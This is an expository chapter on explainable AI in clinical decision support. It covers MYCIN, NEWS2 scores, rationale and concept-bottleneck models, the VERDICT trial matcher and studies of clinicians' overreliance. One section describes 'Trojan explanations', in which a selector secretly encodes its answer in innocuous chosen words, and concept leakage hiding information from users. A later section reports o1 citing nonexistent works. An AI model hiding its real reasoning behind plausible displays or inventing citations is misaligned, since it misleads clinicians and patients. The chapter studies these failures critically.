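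During a MYCIN consultation, the doctor could type WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, the program printed Rule 037. MYCIN had already established the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs. Under the rule, if the infection had also begun outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the user typed WHY again, the program printed Rule 003, which used the family to identify the organism. The user then asked HOW the program had established the oxygen needs, and it cited Rule 027. For the stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the user had answered.

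These answers came from a record of every goal the program had pursued, the rules it had tried for each, and whether they had succeeded. The program used templates to translate each rule's code into English. It displayed the same rule it had run, so the explanation couldn't include a reason the program hadn't used.

When Clancey tried to use MYCIN to teach medical students, he found that its rules did not include the reasons behind them (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule said not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug is deposited in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. A doctor who saw only the rule would know what the advice was based on, but couldn't weigh discoloured teeth against a dangerous infection. The program also couldn't justify the order of its questions,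 which often depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules.

### Adding up points

Many hospitals use a simpler calculation, a score that gives points for each abnormal measurement and adds them up. NEWS2, the second version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, is meant to detect patients who are getting worse. NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use it, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review. Here is the score for an invented patient, using the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

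| Measurement | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.4 °C | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response at a total of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response by a team with critical-care skills at 7 or more. It also calls for an urgent review on the ward if any one measurement scores 3. A nurse can check the whole calculation in a few seconds and see what would change the total. With a pulse of 90 instead of 96, this patient's total would be 4, in the low-risk band.

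Anyone can also see what the score leaves out. It doesn't include potassium, so a dangerous potassium level affects the total only if it disturbs one of the listed measurements. Extra oxygen adds 2 points, whatever the amount. *Oxygen therapy in early warning scores* warns that a patient may need more and more oxygen while the total stays the same.

Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, measured how often the score misses urgent cases. They took the first score of 3,990 adults at an emergency department in Sheffield, and clinical experts judged from the records that 164 of them had needed time-critical treatment. Of those 164, 85 (52 per cent) had scored above 4. The other 79 had scored 4 or lower, although each score came with a complete and accurate account of how the computer had reached it. The score missed 18 of the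 21 patients who needed emergency surgery and 4 of the 10 who needed urgent treatment for high or low potassium. About three-quarters of the patients who scored above 4 didn't need time-critical treatment. Researchers have mostly validated NEWS2 as a predictor of death, which is a different task, and Britain's emergency physicians advise against using it as the sole measure of urgency.

### Passing on only the chosen words

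A points system needs measurements, but much of a patient's record is free text. In a select-then-predict model, one neural network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks some of the words. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words, and the user sees the same words on the screen. Lei and colleagues introduced this design in 2016.

Training rewards the selector when the predictor gets the right answer, which alone would encourage it to pass on everything. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) gives a penalty that prevents this:

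λ₁ max(0, |*z*|/*L* − *d*) + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁| / (*L* − 1)

*L* is the number of words in the text, |*z*| is the number selected, and *d* is the share the designer allows. *z*ₜ is 1 if the selector chose word *t* and 0 if it didn't, so the second part counts the places where a selected stretch starts or stops. Suppose *d* is 10 per cent and the selector picks 12 words from a note of 100. The first part is 0.02 before multiplying by λ₁. If the words form one block in the middle of the note, the second part is 2/99 (about 0.02). If they form six separate pairs, the second part rises to 12/99 (about 0.12). The penalty therefore favours short, continuous quotations, which are easier to read.

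*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. This is true of the predictor, but the selector receives the entire note as input, and its choice of words can carry information that the words don't contain.

In the extreme case, the selector works out the answer and passes it to the predictor in code. It might read the whole note and select the word "the" if it predicts that the patient will deteriorate, or "and" if it doesn't. Because the two networks train together, the predictor can learn what the code means. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that this kind of training permits such codes, and that a penalty on longer selections favours a code that uses a single input. *This Reads Like That* (2023) reports that Jacovi and Goldberg called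 the results "Trojan explanations".

A doctor would be suspicious of a screen that showed only "the", but would be much less likely to notice a selector that had already computed its answer and then picked a plausible phrase to match. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem can also arise without a code. The selector may happen to choose an irrelevant phrase more often from texts with one label, and the predictor then learns to treat that phrase as evidence for the label, although the two are not linked in the original data.

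A selection can show exactly what the predictor used and still leave out something important. If a selector dropped the "no" from the earlier penicillin note, the predictor would give a false warning, and the screen would accurately show the words that led to it. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that if nobody can understand why the selector chose certain words, accepting its choice is little different from accepting an unexplained prediction.

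Engineers can test for codes by giving the selected words to a separate predictor that didn't train with the selector. If accuracy collapses, the words were useful only to the original predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a different design, in which the model classifies the full text and the software then adds words to the displayed selection until those words alone produce the same prediction. Training no longer rewards codes, but this design gives up the guarantee that the prediction was computed only from the displayed words. They are enough to reproduce the prediction, but the model made it from the full text.

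### Predicting named findings first

A concept bottleneck model scores concepts that people can name before it calculates its output. For a chest X-ray, one network might score each of several findings from 0 to 1, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. A second part of the model, often a weighted sum like the logistic regression described earlier, calculates the risk from those scores alone. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can correct its score, and the software recalculates the risk.

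The weak point is the score. A finding is either present or absent, but a number between 0 and 1 has room for much more information. Suppose that half of all patients will need intensive care and that, in this hospital's data, fluid around the lungs has no connection with which half. A model could still learn these scores:

| | Will need intensive care | Won't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid present | 0.9 | 0.8 |
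| Fluid absent | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Rounded to yes or no, every score is correct. Yet the exact score also reveals whether the patient will need intensive care, and the second part of the model can use it. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a measure of it for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *c* is the true finding, *ĉ* is the model's score for it, and *y* is the outcome. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and *I* is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. In the example, the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. The true finding removes none of it and the score removes all of it, so leakage is 1, the maximum.

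Leakage can also make a doctor's corrections harmful. If the radiologist confirms the fluid by changing 0.8 or 0.9 to 1, the hidden signal disappears and the prediction may get worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting a leaky model may reduce its accuracy for this reason.

Leakage is smaller in real models. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained four designs once each and found average leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.108 for the worst of the other three. The design with the lowest leakage, 0.002, predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores leak almost nothing because the prediction doesn't depend on them, so a buyer who compared only leakage would choose the model with the least informative display. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts bypassing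 the concepts in this way as another route for leakage.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second step would remove the hidden signal in the table above. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. The remedy is partial because ten yes-or-no findings still have 1,024 combinations, and a model could in principle encode other information by misreporting a minor finding. A radiologist who checked that finding against the image could catch the error.

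### VERDICT and clinical trials

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) presents VERDICT, a system that applies the same division of labour to text. VERDICT decides whether a patient meets a clinical trial's entry requirements. Language models translate the requirements into logical conditions and search the patient's record for the value of each. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once, then makes the decision.

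Take an invented trial with four requirements and a patient whose record covers two of them:

| Requirement | Patient's record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or over | 70 years old | Observed |
| Potassium no higher than 5.0 | 5.4 | Observed |
| Not on dialysis | No mention; hospital policy is to assume not | Imputed |
| Can attend weekly visits | No mention; no policy applies | Unresolved |

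The potassium value makes it impossible to satisfy all four requirements, so the solver returns "ineligible". It then finds the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision, here the potassium alone. It treats the unresolved requirement as met and lists this as an assumption. Finally, a language model turns the result into prose for the clinician.

The researchers also tested whether systems in which a language model makes the decision give the real reasons for it. They edited patients' records so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, then ran each system again. The best system reversed its decision in 65 per cent of cases and the worst in 27 per cent. A clinician who checked a sample of the edits accepted only about 80 per cent of them. For VERDICT, the reversal follows from the logic if the language model reads the edited record correctly.

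One clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems without knowing which system had written each one. The clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations to those of an earlier language-model matcher in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. In the comparison with a matcher the researchers had built themselves, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations in 11 cases and the other matcher's in three, and called two ties. The clinician also rated VERDICT's explanations higher on all five scales, including how easily a reader could trace each claim to the record.

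These preferences don't show that VERDICT's decisions were right. The researchers chose the cases so that its decision conflicted with the reference answer in half of them. In the first comparison, the clinician liked VERDICT's explanation at least as well as the other in every case, including the eight where its decision was wrong according to the reference answer. The reference answers are also open to question, because a panel of GPT-5 judges supplied them and the clinician at first disagreed with 15 of the 32. But a clear explanation of a wrong decision could still persuade a busy doctor.

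When VERDICT used GPT-5-mini to read the text, it disagreed with the official answers on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs in a second test set. The researchers traced 31 of the disagreements to assumptions about information missing from the records and 10 to misread requirements.

One of VERDICT's sample explanations treated missing information as evidence that a patient met a trial requirement. A sleep apnoea trial required a stable medical history with no change in medicines that affect sleepiness. The record of a ten-year-old boy didn't mention his medicines, as three other systems noted. VERDICT's explanation listed the requirement as met, but further down it included an instruction for the clinician to confirm whether his medicines had changed. In another sample, VERDICT declared a man eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung, although his age was the only inclusion requirement his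 record confirmed. The explanation disclosed this and listed the other requirements for staff to check, but a reader who stopped at "eligible" would have been misled.

The records in both test sets were synthetic, and those in the first had a median length of 70 words. For the second set, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs but scored only the 363 whose trials already had a formal version. If the other trials were harder to translate into logic, the results overstate how well VERDICT would perform in practice.

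### Interpretable models and accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on the bird-identifying network ProtoPNet, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. She reasoned that an added explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. She also denied that interpretability generally reduces accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. Critics point to images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little and a network has to learn which patterns matter.

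The VERDICT study offers evidence for both sides on free text. These are F1 scores for eligibility decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Language model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver | Another solver-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First test set* | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 | – |
| *Second test set* | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
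| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.470 |

VERDICT came first with all six models, so making the decision by explicit logic didn't reduce accuracy here. The other solver-based system did worse every time than the best system without a solver, which suggests that VERDICT's advantage comes from how it handles evidence and missing information. On the first test set, its lead was smallest with the strongest model, and none of the six models is among the strongest available now. VERDICT is only partly interpretable in Rudin's sense, because a language model still reads the record.

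The critics have stronger evidence from image models. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026) used photographs of birds to examine a variant of the concept bottleneck that represents each concept internally as a list of numbers but displays a single score for it. The researchers trained simple classifiers to name the species, some from the displayed scores and others from the internal numbers. The classifiers that used the internal numbers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in one setting and 16.3 points more accurate in a harder one. These gaps roughly estimate how much accuracy the model would lose if a designer restricted it to the displayed scores. They also mean that a concept model can match a black box's accuracy partly by using information its users never see.

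Some of that loss might be worth accepting. The extra information could include real signs missing from the list of concepts, which specialists could then name and add. It could also include accidental patterns in the data, like the traces of image compression that misled ProtoPNet. Both would raise accuracy on photographs from the same collection, so designers need images from another source to tell them apart.

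The misses in Sheffield have a different cause. A more complex model using the same seven observations might have found a few more of the urgent patients, but a patient with an open fracture or a high potassium level may have normal values for all seven. To identify those patients, a hospital has to add the X-ray or the blood test to the inputs, whichever kind of model it uses.

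## What people do with the evidence they are shown

The clinician who judged VERDICT's explanations often liked them even when the decision was wrong. People may like an explanation without acting on it, so researchers also give participants advice that is sometimes wrong and record whether they follow it. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and the general tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions is called automation bias. Designers who show sources to prevent overreliance assume that people will open them, understand them, and change their minds when a source contradicts the output.

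### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the output. Its main example is a maze, where the task is to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

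Suppose solving a problem alone takes time *s*, checking the AI's answer takes time *c*, and the AI is right with probability *p*. Someone who checks every answer, and solves the problem alone whenever the check fails, spends on average

*c* + (1 − *p*)*s*

Checking the AI's answer saves time on average when *c* < *ps*, where *c* is the time a check takes, *p* is the probability that the AI is right, and *s* is the time the task takes without the AI. If a diagnosis takes ten minutes and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, checking saves time as long as it takes less than eight minutes. The calculation assumes that a check always gives the right verdict.

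If people can reliably tell whether an AI's answer is correct, even a poor AI can make them more accurate. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time, advising someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone. This person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the remaining problems alone, and so is right 82 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). But checking an answer would have to take less than a tenth as long as solving the problem for the AI to save time as well.

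To test the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five experiments where it did, which involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, most of which showed people the inputs that mattered most to the model. In those three, it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

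The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and they did so when the experiments' results were already known. None of the five successes involved a clinical decision. The table does include a study of sepsis treatment, in which the explanations didn't allow verification and the combination of doctor and AI did no better.

The same kind of explanation can be useful for one question and useless for another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. If someone asks whether a film review is favourable and is shown highlighted praise from its opening, they still have to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

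Many medical outputs are more like the film review. In the potassium case, a doctor can confirm in seconds that 6.2 is above the limit of 6.0, but confirming that the patient should stop the drug takes another blood sample. A doctor can't verify a prediction that a patient will deteriorate before having to act on it. Fok and Weld accept that partial verification can still help if it makes checking easy enough. They also suspect that a person choosing the nearest of three exits from a maze would need to see the shortest path to each one, because a path to the recommended exit doesn't show whether another exit is nearer. Similarly, evidence that a drug works doesn't show that it is the best choice.

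For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness (whether the source drove the output), since a person who can confirm an answer doesn't need to know how the AI reached it. That is right for a doctor treating a patient, provided the check covers everything the decision depends on. It doesn't help an engineer who has to predict where the system will fail next, and Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations may be useful for that.

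An explanation might also help by exposing a bad model. If a program that looks for lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has reason to distrust it. But in a 2023 *JAMA* trial, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with predictions from AI models, some of them systematically biased. The biased models made the clinicians' diagnoses worse, and image explanations did not undo the harm.

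### How often people open the sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether sources were present at all. They asked 308 American adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from an invented AI called Theta, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. These are the shares of participants who agreed with the AI:

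| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, while explanations made them more likely to agree in both cases. Agreement with wrong answers was still high in every row, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

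Participants opened at least one link for only 22 to 28 per cent of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them and 20 per cent when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may arise because more careful participants opened links.

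Links also made people more confident. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 4.9 without links to 5.4 with them, although most participants still answered incorrectly. Some said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

In Kim and colleagues' study, the linked pages were real and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so a reader could find the contradiction. A system that writes its answer first and then searches for text to fit it may link to pages that repeat its mistake. The study's results don't show that links would reduce overreliance in that case, and links could increase it.

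In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the output. In their experiment, 208 crowdworkers each assessed eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, the screen showed an AI verdict of true or false, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two expandable boxes containing the documents behind the verdict. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

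In this study, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants reported using the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions, the AI's explanation in 52 per cent, its verdict in 41 per cent and its certainty in 31 per cent. They followed 73.4 per cent of the correct verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the incorrect ones.

Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment did not measure the effect of providing it, and the low rate of overreliance can't be attributed to it. The 35.7 per cent also can't be compared with the much higher figures in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because their participants had to pick an answer, while Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research whenever they were unsure. They did so for about a quarter of the correct verdicts too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language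 Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes the same experiment as a chapter, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The large difference in opening rates is most likely due to effort, since opening a box on the screen is easier than following a link to another site and finding the relevant passage. People may also have thought that fact-checking needed more care than answering trivia, though Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people opened only about 7 per cent of links even for health questions.

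The task also encouraged reading. In a pilot version with no time limit, participants had to say whether each claim was true. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. When the evidence is two short documents, checking the AI's answer is nearly the same job as solving the problem alone. The high opening rate may not carry over to a patient's chart with hundreds of notes.

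Explanations reduced how much people read. Of the participants who saw only the verdict and certainty, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who also had a written explanation. The groups followed incorrect verdicts at similar rates, so the explanations saved some reading without measurable harm. But whether it is safe to read less depends on how accurately an explanation represents the documents. One claim held that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was used to build it. The first document's headline began by denying that a professor had said this, yet one of the AI's explanations took the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from that headline and counted them as agreeing with the claim. The explanation had quoted the full headline one point earlier, so a careful reader could notice the mistake without opening the document.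 If it had quoted only the fragment, the reader would have had to open the document to notice.

Warren and colleagues removed the publishers' names from the documents and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess the sources, and were more willing to believe a document that contained statistics. Statistics are a poor substitute for a publisher's name and date for judging reliability, so a clinical display should show the name and date with the text.

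### Physicians' judgement of citations

Doctors know more than crowdworkers and have more reason to care about sources, but their satisfaction with an answer may be a poor guide to the quality of its references. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) was a prospective study at an Israeli teaching hospital. Five physicians put 25 real treatment dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, and rated the final answers. For each of 25 other dilemmas, they rated four answers, one written by a human researcher and the rest by AI, without knowing which was which.

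The median rating for the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages. Other researchers checked whether each cited work existed, whether its details were correct, and whether it was relevant. About 65 per cent of the works o1 cited did not exist, while all of those OpenEvidence cited did, yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all the AI answers, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality. The human answers, whose references all existed, had the same overall median, though the physicians rated them somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity.

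Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as a reason. Their study can't establish that, because the questionnaire asked about qualities such as relevance, clarity and length but not about the references, and nobody measured whether the answers were clinically correct. A physician who already knew an answer was sound might also not mind bad references. Ethics rules also prevented the physicians from using the answers in their patients' care, which removed one reason to check them. The study included only five physicians, but it still gives hospitals good reason not to treat a satisfaction survey as a test of a system's citations.

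### Decisions in two minutes

A trauma team may have to decide about a blood transfusion before anyone has finished examining the patient, and without time to consult a guideline. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested what helps in that situation with 35 clinicians, nearly all doctors, from six US health systems.

Each clinician worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. A voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds, and the clinician had to decide on several treatments, including a transfusion and brain surgery, no later than 30 seconds after it finished. Three cases came with no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them, marking abnormal values and changes in vital signs. In the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation when the voice finished.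 The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Findings alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Findings and recommendation, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Findings and recommendation, against findings alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means correct decisions were more likely with the first kind of support. Only the full display was clearly better than no support, and it didn't slow the clinicians down. Displaying the findings alone may have helped a little or not at all. The last row is also inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a recommendation is better than organising the findings well.

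It isn't clear that the recommendations caused the improvement. In about a third of decisions, the clinician had moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians' accuracy also didn't differ detectably between cases with correct and incorrect recommendations, although there were few incorrect ones.

The timing of the answers also suggests that the advice may have helped less than the odds ratio indicates. The two displays were identical until the voice finished, yet among final answers that clinicians gave before then, 64 per cent were correct in the cases with recommendations, against 55 per cent in those with findings alone. Some of this gap could arise because clinicians who corrected a mistake after seeing the recommendation no longer counted among the early answers.

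These records also show how easily overreliance can be overstated. Clinicians saw an incorrect recommendation in 71 decisions, and their final answer matched it in 34. But in 26 of those 34, they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, so at most eight answers could have come from following it. A study that recorded only final answers would have counted all 34 as overreliance. To separate agreement from influence, researchers need either each person's earlier answer or a comparison group that gets the same cases without the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised simulation with physicians, includes such a group, although its members could not consult the other diagnostic aids they would have in an ordinary clinic.

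Mastrianni and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on time pressure with non-experts. When participants saw an AI's risk prediction first, those with less time stayed closer to it, even when it was wrong. Those with less time were also less likely to give up their own decision for the AI's advice if they had decided first. Time pressure therefore made people stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

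None of these experiments tested pilots or soldiers. However, the crew at Kegworth also kept to their first diagnosis, even though gauges that could have shown it was wrong were in view.

### Expertise and workload

To verify an answer, a person has to know what a correct one would look like. Almost anyone can follow a line through a maze, and anyone who can divide could catch one of Theta's errors. Its output stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. In medicine, noticing a contradiction can take years of training. The analyser had accepted a potassium reading that the physicians in Verona questioned because it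 didn't fit the patient.

Experts can also reject good advice. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that when people see a recommendation without reasons, experts tend to rely on their own knowledge and novices rely too much on the tool. Eighteen of the trauma clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and twelve said they had ignored them. One surgical trainee said that in a real emergency "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Others worried about the legal consequences if they overruled a recommendation and the patient did badly. That worry could influence even a doctor who had read all the evidence and disagreed with the AI.

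Workload limits checking even when people know how to do it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a link. At that rate, a doctor with 60 AI outputs to check in a day would need an extra hour.

Checking also finds fewer errors as a system improves. A doctor who checks every output will find an error about once in five checks if 80 per cent of outputs are right, but only once in a hundred if 99 per cent are, and less often if some checks miss the error. Most people will check less after dozens of correct outputs, though the next error could harm a patient just as much. A hospital can have software look for mismatched numbers and missing references first and reserve the doctor's time for outputs that would change a treatment, since telling staff to be careful won't solve the problem.

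### Arranging the evidence

The most common design puts the evidence beside the output. It requires little effort from users, and the fact-checking experiment suggests that people will read evidence if it is short and already on the screen. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before building their display. Seventeen wanted to see the recommended treatment and 15 wanted the patient information the model had used, but only three wanted details of the model's performance. The drawback of this design is that users usually see the answer first and read the evidence with it in mind.

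Designers can avoid this by showing the evidence before the recommendation, as the trauma display did. In an emergency, findings arrive one by one, so the software can organise them until it has enough to make a recommendation. Waiting longer lets the software base its recommendation on more findings, but the doctor may have acted by the time it appears.

Some designs leave out the AI's recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a nutrition experiment in which people who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people with no AI support, while those who received a recommendation after deciding did not. This learning matters for training junior doctors, even if it doesn't improve the decision at hand.

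A stricter design requires users to give their own judgement before they see the software's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think a problem through before they see or accept advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), doctors first said whether each of 20 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. They then saw the AI's marks on the same image and said whether they would order a CT scan. The study concludes that the AI redirected the use of CT rather than reducing it. The study relied partly on doctors' own reports of whether the AI had changed their minds, because doctors who first answered "yes" or "no" had not yet said whether they would order a scan.

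If doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, they have an independent opinion to compare with it, and the hospital has a record of what the AI changed. But doing so can also make people cling to their first answer. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, such designs can reduce acceptance of AI advice whether or not the advice is correct. Miller describes experiments in which cognitive forcing slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked it least of the designs they tried. Asking for a first judgement takes extra minutes, so it makes most sense for decisions that are rare, serious and not urgent.

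Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation, and that the software still explains just one option. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the software normally recommends nothing. It may narrow the options to the plausible ones, and the user chooses which to examine. The software then lists evidence for and against each option the user chooses.

In one example, a skin lesion has seven possible diagnoses. The software highlights three as plausible, including basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. If the doctor selects it, the screen lists the lesion's place on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at melanoma in the same way, and so see evidence about the alternatives too.

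Miller supports the idea with a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it. A display that makes such evidence easy to find should help more people work that way.

Miller made the proposal in a position paper and had not tested it in an experiment. He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. At a talk he gave, all but three of more than 100 people preferred a friend who offers evidence for and against their ideas to one who just gives an answer and defends it. But clinicians who used real displays tended to prefer other designs. The trauma clinicians liked the display with recommendations best.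 When Mastrianni and colleagues showed physicians an early layout that separated evidence for and against a treatment, several preferred one that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time.

The trauma experiment doesn't refute evaluative AI, because the version that showed only findings didn't sort them by option or let clinicians choose what to examine. It also doesn't show that withholding the recommendation does harm, since the comparison between the two displays was inconclusive. But two minutes is little time to examine several options, and Miller recommends his approach for less frequent decisions, where people have time to explore.

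The doctor treating the patient on spironolactone has time to use a display that lists the evidence for and against stopping the drug. The list for stopping would include the potassium reading of 6.2 and the protocol's limit of 6.0. The list against would include the laboratory's comment about damaged blood cells and the drug's benefit in severe heart failure. A doctor who saw both lists would probably order another blood test. But if the software failed to retrieve the comment, the case against stopping would look weaker than it is, so the display should state which records the software searched and whether it checked for comments on the sample.

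## What counts as an adequate evidentiary basis

The case for stopping spironolactone listed a potassium reading of 6.2 and a protocol with a limit of 6.0. Both are real, and together they support the advice. Whether they are enough to act on depends on what else the hospital knows about the patient and which action the doctor is considering.

### Two true sources and a bad decision

The laboratory's comment about damaged blood cells removes the reason for trusting the potassium reading, but doesn't show that the patient's potassium is normal. The philosopher John Pollock called a fact like this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a second sample that gave 4.6. Software that checks records for contradictions could catch the second sample, because 4.6 conflicts with 6.2, but it would probably miss the comment, because "sample haemolysed"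 doesn't conflict with any number.

Some invented figures show how much difference the comment can make. Suppose the hospital looks back at 100 readings of 6.2 and establishes each patient's true potassium from a second sample:

| Laboratory comment | Readings | True level above 6.0 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Haemolysis | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All readings | 100 | 76 | 76% |

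A doctor who sees only the reading and the protocol should estimate a 76 per cent chance that the true level is above the limit. Seeing the comment as well should lower that estimate to 20 per cent.

Whether 20 per cent is enough depends on the action. Let *p* be the chance that the level is above the limit, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *H* the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

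*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Skipping one dose does little harm if the reading is false, so let *H* be 1 and *B* be 6. The doctor should then skip the dose if the chance that the reading is correct is above 1/7, or about 14 per cent. Stopping the drug for good deprives a heart-failure patient of a treatment that can prolong life, so let *H* be 8. With *B* at 12, the threshold is 40 per cent. The displayed sources alone would justify either step. When the comment is also considered, the evidence justifies skipping a dose and drawing blood again, but not stopping the drug.

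### Applying criteria to the ward display

Hospitals rarely have figures like these, so they need criteria people can apply without them. A basis is adequate if its sources are named and current, its data are sound, it fits the patient, and the research behind it is strong enough for the decision. An adequate basis also includes contrary evidence, states what evidence is missing, counts each source only once, and leaves the reader enough time to review it.

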